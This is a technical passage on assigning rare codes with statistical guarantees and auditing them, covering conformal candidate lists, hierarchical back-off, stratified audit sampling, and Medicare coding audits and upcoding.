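The standard method meets its target but covers 39% of the species poorly. A separate threshold for each species fixes this only by putting most species on every list, including 105 that had no calibration images. The prevalence-adjusted score adds one species to the average list and cuts the number of poorly covered species by more than half. An older method that shares thresholds among species with similar scores does no better than the standard one, because it uses the standard threshold for species too rare to group.

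Coverage for a single species is a rough estimate because 69% of the Pl@ntNet species have fewer than ten test images. Ding and colleagues therefore also built a smaller version of the dataset with 100 test images for each of 330 species, and the averages over species followed a similar pattern.

On iNaturalist, the prevalence-adjusted score made less difference because species frequencies are less uneven there. It reduced the share of poorly covered species from 5.8% to 4.2% and lengthened the average list from 10.9 to 11.3 species. Separate thresholds gave lists of 7,430 species.

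### Deriving the prevalence-adjusted score

The prevalence-adjusted score is designed to achieve high macro-coverage, the average of each code's coverage, with lists as short as possible. Adding a code to a list increases that code's coverage but leaves one more entry to read.

In the example with 240 notes, adding either code to all the lists costs 240 entries. The common code gains 200 of its 10,000 items, or 2 percentage points of coverage. The rare code gains 40 of its 100 items, or 40 points. For the same price, the rare code therefore adds 20 times as much to macro-coverage. In general, with K codes on the list, Bayes' rule gives:

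gain / price = P(text | code) / (K × P(text)) = P(code | text) / (K × P(code))

K is the same for every code, so the best lists contain the codes with the highest ratio of P(code | text) to P(code). Ding and colleagues prove this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about optimal statistical tests. If the aim is coverage over all items, the same reasoning leads to selecting codes by P(code | text) alone, as in the standard method.

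The true probabilities are unknown, so the score divides the model's probability for a code by that code's share of the training data, as logit adjustment does. The threshold step stays the same, which preserves the guarantee of 90% over all items. The score is as sensitive as logit adjustment to small errors in the model's probabilities for rare codes, but here a false positive only lengthens a list instead of putting a wrong code on a record.

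Users can also give some codes extra weight. Ding and colleagues did this for 33 at-risk plant species, weighting them up to 1,000 times as heavily as the others. Coverage of those species rose, lists grew slightly, and coverage of the other species did not visibly change. A hospital could similarly give extra weight to diagnoses that are dangerous to miss.

The adjustment does not help every rare class. White forsythia (*Abeliophyllum distichum*), an endangered shrub, has four images in Pl@ntNet-300K. The adjusted lists for its test images averaged six species and never included it, though with so few images this could be due to chance.

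### Interpolating between thresholds

Ding and colleagues' other method mixes the standard threshold with the separate one for each code:

threshold for a code = τ × its own threshold + (1 − τ) × the standard threshold

The method treats an infinite threshold as 1, the highest possible score. If the standard threshold is 0.85 and τ is 0.9, a code with fewer than nine calibration examples gets a threshold of 0.985, so it needs a probability of only 1.5%, instead of 15%, to go on the list. If τ is 0.99, it needs only 0.15%. All codes with fewer than nine examples get the same lower cut-off, whether they have eight examples or none.

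The formal guarantee falls from 90% to 80% because a true code can miss the list only if its score exceeds at least one of the two original thresholds, and it exceeds each one at most 10% of the time. In the tests, actual coverage stayed at 90% or above.

The best list length depends on who reads the list. Ding and colleagues simulated an expert, who always recognises the right species on a list, and a guesser, who picks from the list at random. Lists from separate thresholds worked well only for the expert. The simulation ignored the effort of reading 780 entries and included no real people, who might accept the common code at the top.

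### What the guarantees mean for one rare code

In *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, Liu, Huang and Ong (2025) try to give common and rare classes similar coverage. They define the head as the fewest classes that together make up a set share of the items, such as half, and call the rest the tail. Their tail-aware score penalises a head class when it ranks low among the model's predictions for an item. This removes unlikely head classes from the lists, so the threshold has to loosen to keep overall coverage at 90%, which lets in more tail classes.

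On a long-tailed set of photographs with 1,000 classes, Liu and colleagues' method narrowed the gap between head and tail coverage from 7.5 to 1.2 points, while lists grew from 15.4 to 17.9 classes. Using a separate threshold for every class gave lists of about 943 classes. Liu and colleagues also prove that at least one setting of their method makes the gap no wider than it is under the standard method. This guarantee is weak, because a setting that never applies the penalty also satisfies it.

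A simpler method in the same tests computes one threshold for the head and another for the whole tail. It narrowed the gap to 2.0 points with lists of 17.2 classes, and guarantees 90% coverage for tail items taken together. This may be the most practical guarantee for a long code list, since the tail as a whole usually has plenty of calibration items.

*Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) gives the first method that guarantees macro-coverage itself. The method weights the calibration items so that each code has the same total weight, then takes the threshold from the weighted scores. A small correction allows for the code with the fewest examples. If that code has one example and the list has 1,000 codes, the correction is 0.1 percentage points. The proof compares each item only with others under the same code, so an agency should be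 able to add extra items for rare codes to the calibration set, provided they are typical of their codes.

Codes with no calibration items are a bigger obstacle, because the method treats their scores as infinite. If they make up more than 10% of the list, a 90% target puts every code on every candidate list. In Nguyen and colleagues' split of MIMIC-IV, the test set lacks about 65% of the codes, so a calibration set of that size would be useless for this purpose. Users can reduce the weight of missing codes after seeing which ones are missing, but those codes then count for little in the guarantee. Another option is to give equal weight to each group of related codes, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues do with plant genera, because fewer groups than codes would have no calibration items.

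In their test on Pl@ntNet with a macro-coverage target of 95%, lists averaged 4.4 species with the prevalence-adjusted score, 9.2 with the ordinary score, and 263 with separate thresholds. However, they used a reduced set of 330 species with at least 101 images each, so the result is weak evidence about classes with three examples.

| Method, with a 90% target | What it guarantees | Promise to a code with three calibration items |
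|---|---|---|
| Standard, prevalence-adjusted or tail-aware | 90% of all items | none |
| Interpolated threshold | 80% of all items | none |
| One threshold each for head and tail | 90% of head items and 90% of tail items | none individually |
| Macro-coverage | 90% on average over codes | none individually |
| Separate threshold per code | 90% for each code | 90%, by being on every list |

Even the macro-coverage guarantee allows a tenth of the codes to have no coverage if the lists always cover the others. With three examples of a code, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for that code and also keep it off irrelevant lists.

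### Candidate lists for text

Published work on text coding is at an early stage. *Language Models for Automated Coding in Official Statistics* (Bruno, Di Zio and Ortame, 2025) proposes conformal prediction for language models that assign codes from classifications such as NACE, but the workshop abstract contains no results.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) already produces candidate lists for industry codes with Survey Assist, and it plans to add occupation codes. Survey Assist builds on the ONS Data Science Campus's *ClassifAI*, an experimental pipeline that searches code descriptions. Searching the descriptions and then having a model choose from the results does not guarantee coverage. The agency's clerk-coded test responses could serve as a calibration set, though many rare occupations would have few or no examples.

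Conformal prediction also needs a score for every code, which a model that writes out one answer does not supply. Similarity scores from a search could be used instead, but the list cannot include a code that the search fails to return. The search missed the right group for 12.2% of jobs in Langezaal and colleagues' occupational data, so no threshold could achieve more than 87.8% coverage there. For Puts's Spanish diagnoses, the limit would be 57.9% with 50 results.

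### Backing off to a broader code

In a hierarchical code list, a system can return a heading when it is unsure of the full code. A heading's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the full codes beneath it. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) describes a method that starts from the most likely full code and moves up the hierarchy until the probability reaches a threshold.

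Suppose a model reads a badly written note about the broken wrist. It assigns a probability of 45% to S52.501A (right arm), 40% to S52.502A (left arm), 10% to S52.531A (a Colles' fracture) and 5% to M80.031A (a fracture due to osteoporosis).

| Step | Entry | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S52.501A, unspecified fracture of the lower end of the right radius, initial encounter | 45% |
| 2 | S52.501, the same fracture at any encounter | 45% |
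| 3 | S52.50, the same fracture in either arm | 85% |
| 4 | S52.5, any fracture of the lower end of the radius | 95% |

With a threshold of 90%, the system returns S52.5. Raising the threshold cannot make a correct answer wrong, because every heading above a correct entry is also correct. It can make the answer too broad to be useful, since the top of the hierarchy is always correct.

Goren and colleagues therefore also measure how specific an answer is:

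specificity = 1 − log(full codes under the entry) / log(full codes on the list)

Scores range from 0 for the whole list to 1 for a full code. S52.50 covers 48 of the roughly 74,000 full codes in ICD-10-CM, so it scores about 0.65.

They compared climbing with ordinary abstention on 1,115 image models, plotting the error rate against specificity. Climbing reduced the area under this curve by 15% on average, and by 24% for six models trained on species photographs. They also set the threshold from 5,000 calibration images, much as in split conformal prediction. With targets of 95% and 99%, average accuracy was within 0.02 points of the target, but specificity was 0.76 at the lower target and 0.40 at the higher one.

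These accuracy targets are averages over all images, so they share the weakness of the standard candidate list. In the example of 240 notes, a method with an 80% target assigns the common code every time and misses all 40 notes that need the rare code. If the two codes share a heading, a method with a 90% target returns that heading for every note. The 40 rare notes then get a correct but vague answer, but the 200 common notes lose their exact code.

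Moving up to a broader code also fails when the likely codes are in different branches. Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025) show a photograph of bird's-foot trefoil in *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*. The smallest single heading that meets the target for this photograph contains all 1,000 species in the collection. When they allowed up to three entries, the answer shrank to three species, including the right one. For the broken wrist, S52.5 and M80.031A together cover all four possibilities, although they are in different chapters. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) also combines entries from different levels while keeping the coverage guarantee. Such lists could help when a rare disease resembles a common one from another chapter.

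A system cannot add up probabilities when the language model returns only its answer. Xie, Lesperance and Taylor (2026), in *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning*, trained small models to predict whether a language model's answer was right at each taxonomic rank. On long-tailed biodiversity data, these small models reached an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.80, compared with 0.57 for token likelihood. These figures combine common and rare species, so the common ones may account for much of the improvement.

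### When the institution needs the full code

*Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) distinguishes tasks that accept a broad heading from those that require an entry at the lowest level. Biologists can record an organism by genus alone, but US medical bills require a full-length code and US customs requires a ten-digit code. Some users of the Office for National Statistics' labour survey need five-digit industry codes and four-digit occupation codes.

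In such cases, a heading is useful only as an intermediate result. A reviewer who receives S52.5 knows which part of the record to read, and the two leading codes beneath it show that the side is uncertain. But returning a broader code cannot correct errors near the top of the hierarchy. The best agent on HSCodeComp chose the right chapter for only 82.1% of products, so it would miss a 90% accuracy target even if it returned only chapters.

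A system could get around the requirement by returning an "unspecified" code, such as S52.509A, whenever it has low confidence about the side of the fracture. The code would pass every validity check, even when the note states the side and the coding guidelines therefore rule out the code.

Agencies can use broader codes more freely for statistics, but some occupations lose more detail than others. Fortune-tellers belong to ISCO-08 group 5161, within group 516, "other personal services workers", which also includes undertakers, pet groomers and driving instructors. If a system assigns the broader code more often for rare occupations, the published count of fortune-tellers will be too low while the total for group 516 stays correct. An agency could estimate the shortfall by having clerks fully code a random sample of the items coded only to 516.

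## Audit sampling for rare codes

In an audit, people recode a sample of items and use the differences from the original codes to estimate how many errors the whole set contains. A few hundred random items are enough to estimate overall accuracy, but too few of them will have rare codes to measure accuracy on those codes. That requires a sample designed to include enough items with rare codes, and reviewers who make fewer errors than the system they are checking.

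### What a random sample contains

In the invented workload of 10,000 items, the system assigns the wrong code to 590 items, including 100 of the 200 rare ones. A random audit of 300 items should find about 18 errors, which would put the overall error rate at 5.9%, give or take 2.7 points. The same sample should contain six rare items, three of them miscoded. With so few rare items, the true error rate for rare codes could be anywhere between 12% and 88%.

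About one such sample in twenty would contain no missed rare items. By the rule of three, if n random items contain no errors of some kind, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives a p close to 3/n when n is large. After 300 clean checks, up to 1% of all items could still be missed rare items. In this workload, that is 100 items, or half of those that should have a rare code. For very small samples, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If a system gets all three examples of a code right, its true error rate on that code could still be as high as 63%.

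Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how quickly the cost of random sampling grows. To estimate recall with a standard error of w, an auditor needs

checks = recall × (1 − recall) / (w² × share of items that belong to the class)

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth. Estimating overall accuracy in the invented workload with a standard error of five percentage points takes 22 checks. Estimating recall with the same standard error takes 5,000 checks for the rare codes as a group, and 500,000 for a single code that applies to two in every 10,000 items.

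### The trap in sampling by assigned code

An audit that instead checks every item filed under a rare code will miss rare items that were given common codes. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that all 100 missed rare items received common codes and no common item received a rare one. The 100 items under rare codes are then all correct, so the audit finds no errors. The 100 missed items make up about 1% of the 9,900 items under common codes, and another 300 random checks there would find about three of them.

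The audit measured precision on the rare codes, which is 100%. Recall is 50%, but checking items filed under the rare codes can't show this, because the missed items are filed elsewhere. Checking a fixed number of items under every code has the same weakness, although it looks thorough.

Sampling by assigned code works well for the opposite error, where common items receive rare codes. If 100 common items had wrongly received rare codes, half of the 200 items under those codes would be wrong, and a few dozen checks would reveal the problem. The agent that Yock and colleagues built on Claude Opus 4.6 submitted about two wrong rare codes for every right one, so this quick check is a sensible first step for a system like that.

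### Dividing the common codes into strata

To find items that should have received a rare code but didn't, an auditor has to guess where to look. An item is worth checking if a second system gave it a rare code, since disagreement between systems is a useful if imperfect sign of error. An item filed under a common code is also worth checking if a search of the code descriptions ranks a rare code near the top. Keywords can also help, such as a synonym for a rare disease or the name of a drug used only to treat it.

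In the earlier example of two sibling codes, a keyword search of one million notes for the telltale phrase returns 240. An auditor with access to the full records would find that 40 of these need the rare code. The other 60 notes that need it are scattered among the 999,760 without the phrase. The search is therefore a good way to find errors, but it can't be used to estimate how many are left.

An auditor who wants both has to sample the unflagged items too. Suppose that such flags mark 600 of the 9,900 items under common codes, and that these 600 include 70 of the 100 missed rare items. The auditor samples the flagged and unflagged items as two separate groups, called strata. Missed rare items make up 11.7% of the flagged stratum and 0.3% of the unflagged one.

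Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides a fixed number of checks so that the estimated total has the smallest possible standard error:

checks in a stratum = all checks × (N × S for that stratum) / (sum of N × S over all strata)

N is the number of items in the stratum, and S is √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the rate of missed rare items. For 300 checks, the formula assigns 80 to flagged items and 220 to unflagged ones. The table compares this split with other ways to allocate the same 300 checks.

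| Design | Flagged items checked | Unflagged items checked | Missed rare items found | Average estimate of the total (truth: 100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18 | 282 | 3 | 100 | 56 |
| Neyman allocation | 80 | 220 | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| Mostly flagged | 200 | 100 | 24 | 100 | 54 |
| Flagged only | 300 | 0 | 35 | 70 | 8 |

Finding errors and estimating their number require different sampling designs. Checking mostly flagged items finds eight times as many errors as random sampling, but it barely improves the estimate of the total. Most of the uncertainty in that estimate comes from the 9,300 unflagged items, so Neyman allocation assigns most of the checks to them, even though errors are rare among them.

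The formula uses error rates that the auditor doesn't yet know, but rough guesses are good enough. Guessing 0.1% instead of 0.3% for the unflagged stratum raises the standard error only from 40 to 42. Guessing zero would be a serious mistake, because the formula would then assign no checks to unflagged items.

Flagging generously also helps estimation. If a looser rule flagged 1,000 items and caught 90 of the 100 missed ones, the standard error under Neyman allocation would fall to about 32, even though a smaller share of the flags would be correct.

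### A worked estimate

Suppose the auditor checks 80 flagged and 220 unflagged items, and finds nine missed rare items in the first group and one in the second. A flagged item had an 80 in 600 chance of being in the sample, so each one found stands for 7.5 items. An unflagged item had a 220 in 9,300 chance, so the one found there stands for 42.3. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator:

estimated total = sum over the errors found of 1 / (the item's chance of selection)

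The estimate is 9 × 7.5 + 1 × 42.3, or about 110 missed rare items. The standard error calculated from the sample is 46, which gives a 95% interval from 19 to 200. If the auditor also checks the 100 items under rare codes and finds them all correct, estimated recall is 100 / (100 + 110), or 48%, with an interval from 33% to 84%.

This took 400 checks and still leaves a wide interval. The upper end is probably too optimistic, because the usual formula is unreliable when a stratum contains a single error. An exact calculation shows that there could be about 230 missed items in the unflagged stratum alone. The result rules out the 100% that the check by assigned code seemed to show, but it covers all the rare codes together. For one code with three known examples, it makes more sense to check every item assigned that code, search for items that should have it, and report the counts rather than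 a rate.

The same estimator works when each item has its own chance of selection, based for example on a suspicion score. The chance should rise more slowly than the suspicion. In the example, a flagged item is 36 times as likely as an unflagged one to be a missed rare item, but Neyman allocation gives it less than six times the chance of selection. Very small chances can make the estimate jump, since an error found in an item with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection adds 1,000 to it. Setting a minimum chance for every item limits such jumps.

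### Adjusting the sample along the way

Auditors seldom know in advance which flags are useful for finding errors. In active testing, they check items in batches and use the results of each batch to decide which items to check next. If the first batch shows that keyword matches are mostly false alarms and that disagreements between systems are mostly real errors, they include more disagreements in the next batch.

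Choosing items this way would bias a simple count of errors, so Marchant and Rubinstein weight each checked item by its chance of being selected under random sampling divided by its chance under the design in use when it was selected. They then calculate precision, recall and F1 from the weighted counts. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of checks grows, and that the errors in the estimates approach a normal distribution, so confidence intervals can be calculated. Their method was the best or competitive in six of seven tests against random sampling, stratified sampling and two other weighted methods.

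Small batches are recommended because frequent updates make the sampling more efficient, but they also limit how many people can work at once. The proofs apply to large samples, and an audit that finds only one or two items of a rare code falls far short of that. An auditor who changes the design after every surprise should therefore expect the calculated intervals to be too narrow.

### Using predictions for unchecked items

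Prediction-powered inference combines a model's predictions for all items with human checks on a few of them:

estimated total = sum of predictions over all N items + (N / n) × sum over the n checked items of (human result − prediction)

The first term takes little work to compute but may be biased, and the second uses the checked items to correct the bias. If the checked items are a random sample, the estimate is right on average even if the model is bad. A good model makes the estimate more precise, because the human checks then have to measure only the model's errors.

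For rare codes, using a model's predictions can reduce the standard error very little. Suppose a model gives each flagged item in the example an 11.7% probability of being a missed rare item and each unflagged item 0.3%. Even if these probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the standard error with 300 random checks falls only from 56 to 54, because they don't distinguish the missed items from the other flagged items. Using the predictions multiplies the standard error by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between predictions and results, and here r is only 0.27. Treating every flag as a certain error would raise the standard error to about 131, because 530 of the 600 flags are wrong.

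In the first half of 2025, Statistics Sweden combined models and samples to check the recoding of its business register to the new edition of NACE, a change for which Insee also used language models. In earlier revisions, several people repeated the coding as a quality check, but *Quality Assurance of the Re-coding to NACE Rev. 2.1* (2025) explains that the budget may no longer allow this for the whole register. The new process uses model results for every business, statistical samples that draw on those results, model-assisted manual coding, and codes that people have already assigned. Swedish authorities also use the register for administration, so each business needs the right code even if the totals are accurate.

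### When people check only flagged items

Many organisations review only the items that a rule or a model flags, without drawing a sample, and treat the corrections as a measure of quality. In the example, checking 300 of the 600 flagged items gives an estimate of 70 missed rare items, with a standard error of 8. This estimate is 30 too low, even though it looks like the most precise result in the table, and checking more flagged items would never reveal the shortfall.

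The bias also makes a coding system look better when its error detector is worse. If flags catch 70 of the 100 missed rare items, the system's recall on rare codes appears to be 100 / 170, or 59%, when it is really 50%. If they catch only 30, recall appears to be 77%. An agency that judges a coding system by the corrections to its abstention queue has the same problem, because confident errors never enter the queue. A small random sample of the unflagged items is enough to remove the bias, but the recall estimate will still be uncertain.

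Gan and colleagues propose a useful flag for hospitals. After a coder finishes a record, a model flags codes that it scores very highly but the coder left out, so that the coder can review them. This targets omissions, which a check of the assigned codes cannot find. But classifiers seldom give high scores to rare codes, so most of the flags would probably concern common ones. The flags could considerably reduce total omissions while rare codes are still missed as often as before.

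### Wrong reference codes

In practice, the reference codes also contain errors, which the discussion so far has ignored. Even a very low error rate matters for a rare code. If coders never miss an item that needs the code but give it by mistake to 0.1% of all other items, the mistaken uses will outnumber the correct ones whenever fewer than about 0.1% of items need the code.

| True frequency of the code | Correct items per million | Wrong items per million | Share of items with the code that are wrong |
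|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |

In the last row, about ten in eleven items with the code were given it by mistake. A perfect system would assign the code to the 100 correct items, so its recall measured against these records would appear to be 9%. A classifier trained on these records would learn the code mostly from miscoded items.

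An error rate of 0.1% cannot apply to every rare code, because 13,000 rare codes would then produce an average of 13 wrong codes per record. That rate is plausible for a few codes that coders pick by accident, such as one listed next to a very common code in a drop-down menu. If the error rate is 1 in 100,000 instead, about 9% of the items assigned the code are wrong.

Auditors make the same kind of mistake. In the worked estimate, the single error found among 220 unflagged items accounts for 42 of the 110 estimated errors. If the auditor was wrong about that item, the estimate falls to about 68. A reviewer who wrongly reports a missed rare code in one of every 200 correct items would report about 46 false errors across the whole unflagged stratum, more than the 30 real ones.

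### What hospital records show

Human coders often make errors, but there is little evidence about their accuracy on rare codes. A British review of 32 studies, cited by Gan and colleagues, found a median accuracy of 83.2%, with a range from 50% to 98%. The studies defined accuracy differently, and some counted only errors in the first three characters of a code, although the review found many at the fourth. In a study of 50 hospital episodes, coders got every code right in 54%. None of six leading classifiers did so on more than 1.1% of MIMIC records, but those patients were more seriously ill, and the classifiers were scored against the codes the hospital's coders had assigned.

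Searle and colleagues looked for omitted codes in MIMIC-III by running a program that recognises medical terms over the list of diagnoses in each discharge summary. When the program found a diagnosis whose code was missing from the record, they counted it as a possible omission. For the ten most frequent codes, possible omissions made up 0% to 35% of occurrences. Unspecified high blood pressure, the most frequent code, had 3,312 possible omissions, or 16%.

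Two people, one of them a qualified coder, checked a sample of up to ten suspected omissions per code and confirmed 88%. The program flagged more suspected omissions in records with longer lists of diagnoses (correlation 0.50), which suggests that coders under time pressure leave out more in complicated cases. Secondary conditions such as high blood pressure and anaemia were among the most affected.

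The program covered only the 400 most frequent codes, which make up 76% of all assignments, and ignored the other 6,441. It could also find omissions only where the diagnosis appeared in one section of the summary. Like any audit of flagged items, it shows that omissions exist but does not measure their total number. It also does not show whether coders omit rare codes more often, because the codes are unfamiliar, or less often, because a rare disease is hard to overlook.

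### Models and interviewers in Zambia

Interviewers for Zambia's labour force survey assign occupation and industry codes from lists whose manuals total more than 700 pages. *Transforming Zambia’s Labour Force Survey using artificial intelligence* (Rossow, Edison and colleagues, 2025) compared the interviewers' codes with those of seven language models on 1,000 randomly selected responses. Officials at the statistics agency had coded the same responses independently, and their codes were the reference.

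All seven models agreed with the officials more often than the interviewers did. The best models agreed on about 63% of occupations and 66% of industries, compared with about 51% and 48% for the interviewers. Part of this lead may come from how the reference codes were assigned. Interviewers hear the full answer but often write down only a few words, and the models worked from those words. If the officials did too, an interviewer who correctly used a detail that was spoken but not written down would be counted as wrong.

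Rossow and colleagues also found reference codes they considered wrong. Some descriptions fit two codes equally well. "Retail sale of meat products", for example, could describe a specialised food shop or a general store, and the officials, the interviewers and the models all chose between the two inconsistently. More capable models would not help much with such descriptions, and Rossow and colleagues recommend that interviewers write longer ones.

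A sample of 1,000 is too small to draw conclusions about rare occupations. It averages about two responses for each of the 436 codes, and an occupation held by one worker in 1,000 should appear about once. The researchers acknowledge this limit.

In a later step, Rossow and colleagues had GPT-5 mini recode all 7,701 employed people in the 2022 survey. The interviewers had placed about 127 of them in the armed forces. The model placed about two there, and only about one person was in both groups. The prompt includes a worked example of a soldier, so the model had at least some guidance on the code. Either the interviewers gave many civilians a military code, or the model missed nearly every soldier in the survey. Rossow and colleagues report the difference but did not check which coding was right. At the officials' estimate of one minute per code, reviewing all the disputed cases would take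 about two hours.

### Double coding and adjudication

Double coding is the usual protection against reviewers' errors. Two people code an item without seeing each other's answers, and a third, the adjudicator, decides when they disagree. The reviewers also should not see the system's code, because seeing a plausible but wrong code makes the error harder to notice.

If two coders each give a rare code by mistake to 0.1% of items, and their mistakes are independent, both will do so on only one item in a million. The 1,000 wrong items in the earlier table would fall to one. But coders share training, manuals and search tools. If a tenth of their mistakes come from something they share, such as a misleading index entry, about 100 wrong items would remain. Half of the items that both coders give the rare code would then be wrong, and no adjudicator would see those errors.

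Searle and colleagues calculated that having two coders recode all 52,726 admissions in MIMIC-III would cost about $316,000 and take 115 weeks, at $3 and five minutes per record. At the same price, double coding the 400 items in the worked audit would cost $2,400. If that is too expensive, the second coder can concentrate on the items that affect the estimate most, which are the errors found among unflagged items and everything under a rare code. The second coder also needs to check a random share of the items that the first coder marked as correct, because otherwise double coding can remove false errors but can't add the ones that the first coder missed.

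### How Medicare audits sample and extrapolate

The largest coding audits in the United States exist to recover money. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers to cover people who would otherwise be in its own Medicare plan, and it pays more for members with more serious diagnoses. CMS, which runs Medicare, audits a sample of members by asking the insurer for medical records that support the diagnosis codes it submitted.

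The amount at stake in an audit depends on whether the result is extrapolated. Suppose an audit covers 100 of 8,000 members and finds an average overpayment of $600 per member. Overpayments in the sample total $60,000, but applying the average to all 8,000 members gives $4.8 million. If the standard deviation between members is $2,000, the 90% confidence interval runs from $2.2 million to $7.4 million, so an auditor who wants to avoid overcharging could claim $2.2 million.

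In a rule that took effect in 2023, CMS (2023) decided to extrapolate audit results for years after 2017, using any statistically valid method that suits the audit. A federal court struck down parts of that rule in September 2025, and the government appealed in November. Ferraina (2026), in *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits*, describes the other changes for CMS:

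- In May 2025, the agency announced that it would audit all eligible contracts and work through a backlog of several years.
- Samples now range from 35 to 200 members, depending mainly on the size of the contract.
- Insurers may submit at most two medical records for each group of diagnoses under audit, down from five, although one valid record is still enough.
- CMS plans to give its coders an AI tool, but certified human coders will make every decision that could lead to a finding of overpayment.

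Ferraina cites federal estimates that unsupported diagnoses cost about $17 billion a year. Completed audits for 2011 to 2013 found overpayment rates of 5% to 8%, but the last significant recovery was for payments from 2007.

CMS no longer samples from all members. For the 2020 payment year, it samples only members whom at least one of its two prediction models places in the riskiest quarter of the programme, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026). For 2018 and 2019, it used the riskiest tenth. This is an efficient way to find overpayments, and the results can validly be extrapolated to everyone in that group. They cannot be used to estimate the error rate among other members, just as checking only flagged items could not give the total in the invented workload.

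CMS has not yet decided whether to collect extrapolated amounts for 2020. In August 2026, it published *Payment Year 2024 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Methods and Instructions*. HCC Buddy reports that CMS will calculate the extrapolated amount for 2024 while the appeal continues and decide later whether to collect it.

These audits would reveal almost nothing about a particular rare code, because a diagnosis that one member in 1,000 has will usually be absent from a sample of 200. The audits also start from the codes that the insurer submitted, so they test whether those codes have support and are poorly suited to finding diagnoses that the insurer left out. Insurers have long complained about this, and the law firm WilmerHale (2025) lists credit for underpayments among their standing disputes with CMS.

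Another dispute concerns errors in the reference data. CMS bases the payment for each diagnosis on what patients with that code cost in traditional Medicare, where hardly anyone audits the claims. If some of those patients don't have the disease, their lower costs pull the payment down. Insurers argue that when CMS audits them, it holds them to a stricter standard than the one it used to set the payments, and that it should adjust for the difference. CMS rejected such an adjustment in its 2023 rule.

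The inspector general of the US health department runs separate audits, some of which target particular codes. One looked at acute stroke, an emergency that normally brings a patient to hospital. According to LeadingAge, auditors selected cases in which a physician's record listed an acute stroke but no hospital record did in the same year. Every diagnosis they examined was unsupported, and the inspector general estimated net overpayments of $462 million for 2021. The codes themselves looked normal, so auditors could identify the suspect cases only by the missing hospital records. As with other flagged samples, the 100% error rate applies only to the mismatched cases, not to stroke codes in general.

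Broader audits of two insurance plans found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years (Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*). Upcoding means reporting codes that pay more than the record supports.

### What is known about AI in medical billing

*AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (July 2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, covers tools that write up a patient's visit from a recording and tools that assign billing codes. It notes that few independent studies have measured their accuracy. Some tools may not keep the recording or transcript, in which case an auditor cannot check the AI-written note against what the patient said, and every later check of the codes depends on that note.

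GAO mentions one developer's claim of more than 95% accuracy at a health system with five hospitals. As the invented workload shows, a tool could reach that accuracy and still get every rare code wrong. GAO also warns that errors could make payments too high or too low, and that the tools could raise spending simply by recording more diagnoses and services.

The government's use of AI is hard to assess too. In another July 2026 document, GAO reports that the health department says it is using AI and more coders to speed up the Medicare Advantage audits, but that the department has not provided detailed plans, including what technology it will use. In November, members of Congress asked GAO to investigate how hospitals and insurers use AI for administrative purposes, according to Congressman Chris Pappas' *Pappas Leads Call for GAO Investigation into AI Use by Hospitals* (2026).

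### Errors that pay someone

Many statistical corrections for wrong codes assume that the errors are random. With enough data, random errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The assumption fails when codes determine payment, because an organisation has reason to look for codes that would raise its income and little reason to look for those that would lower it. Even without cheating, a hospital that rechecks only the bills that seem too low will be left with errors that are mostly in its favour.

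Sometimes the errors are deliberate. Parduhn (2026) reports in *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare* that a Florida medical group agreed to pay $542 million after the Justice Department said the group had manufactured diagnosis codes from 2020 to 2024. A classifier trained on such records would learn the false codes as correct, and would score well when tested on more of the same records.

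It is often hard to tell better documentation from upcoding. HLTH (2026) describes Trilliant Health's analysis of institutions that adopted AI note-taking. Coding intensity, a measure of how highly providers code their visits, rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients. Trilliant thinks the likely reason is more complete notes rather than fraud. The American Hospital Association, in *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), accuses insurers of using claims of widespread upcoding as a pretext to cut payments. Total billing would rise under either explanation, but recoding a random sample of visits from before and after adoption could show which is right, if recordings of those visits still exist.

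An audit can test for payment bias by looking at the direction of the errors. Suppose reviewers find 30 cases in which the system confused two neighbouring codes, and 24 of these raised the payment while 6 lowered it. McNemar's test, which Rossow and colleagues used to compare interviewers with a model, calculates

(|24 − 6| − 1)² / (24 + 6) = 9.6

If both directions were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Rarity could still explain the result, because systems tend to replace rare codes with common ones regardless of what the codes pay. Comparing the result with that for pairs of codes that differ in frequency but pay the same would help separate the effect of rarity from that of payment.

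Payment also changes which errors an auditor should expect. When the rare code pays more, wrong uses of it may outnumber correct ones, and checking the items assigned that code will find them. But nobody who handles the bill has a reason to look for missed rare items if the common code pays more. Fixed rules for selecting items also become less effective once people learn them, so an audit of codes that affect payment needs some random selection.
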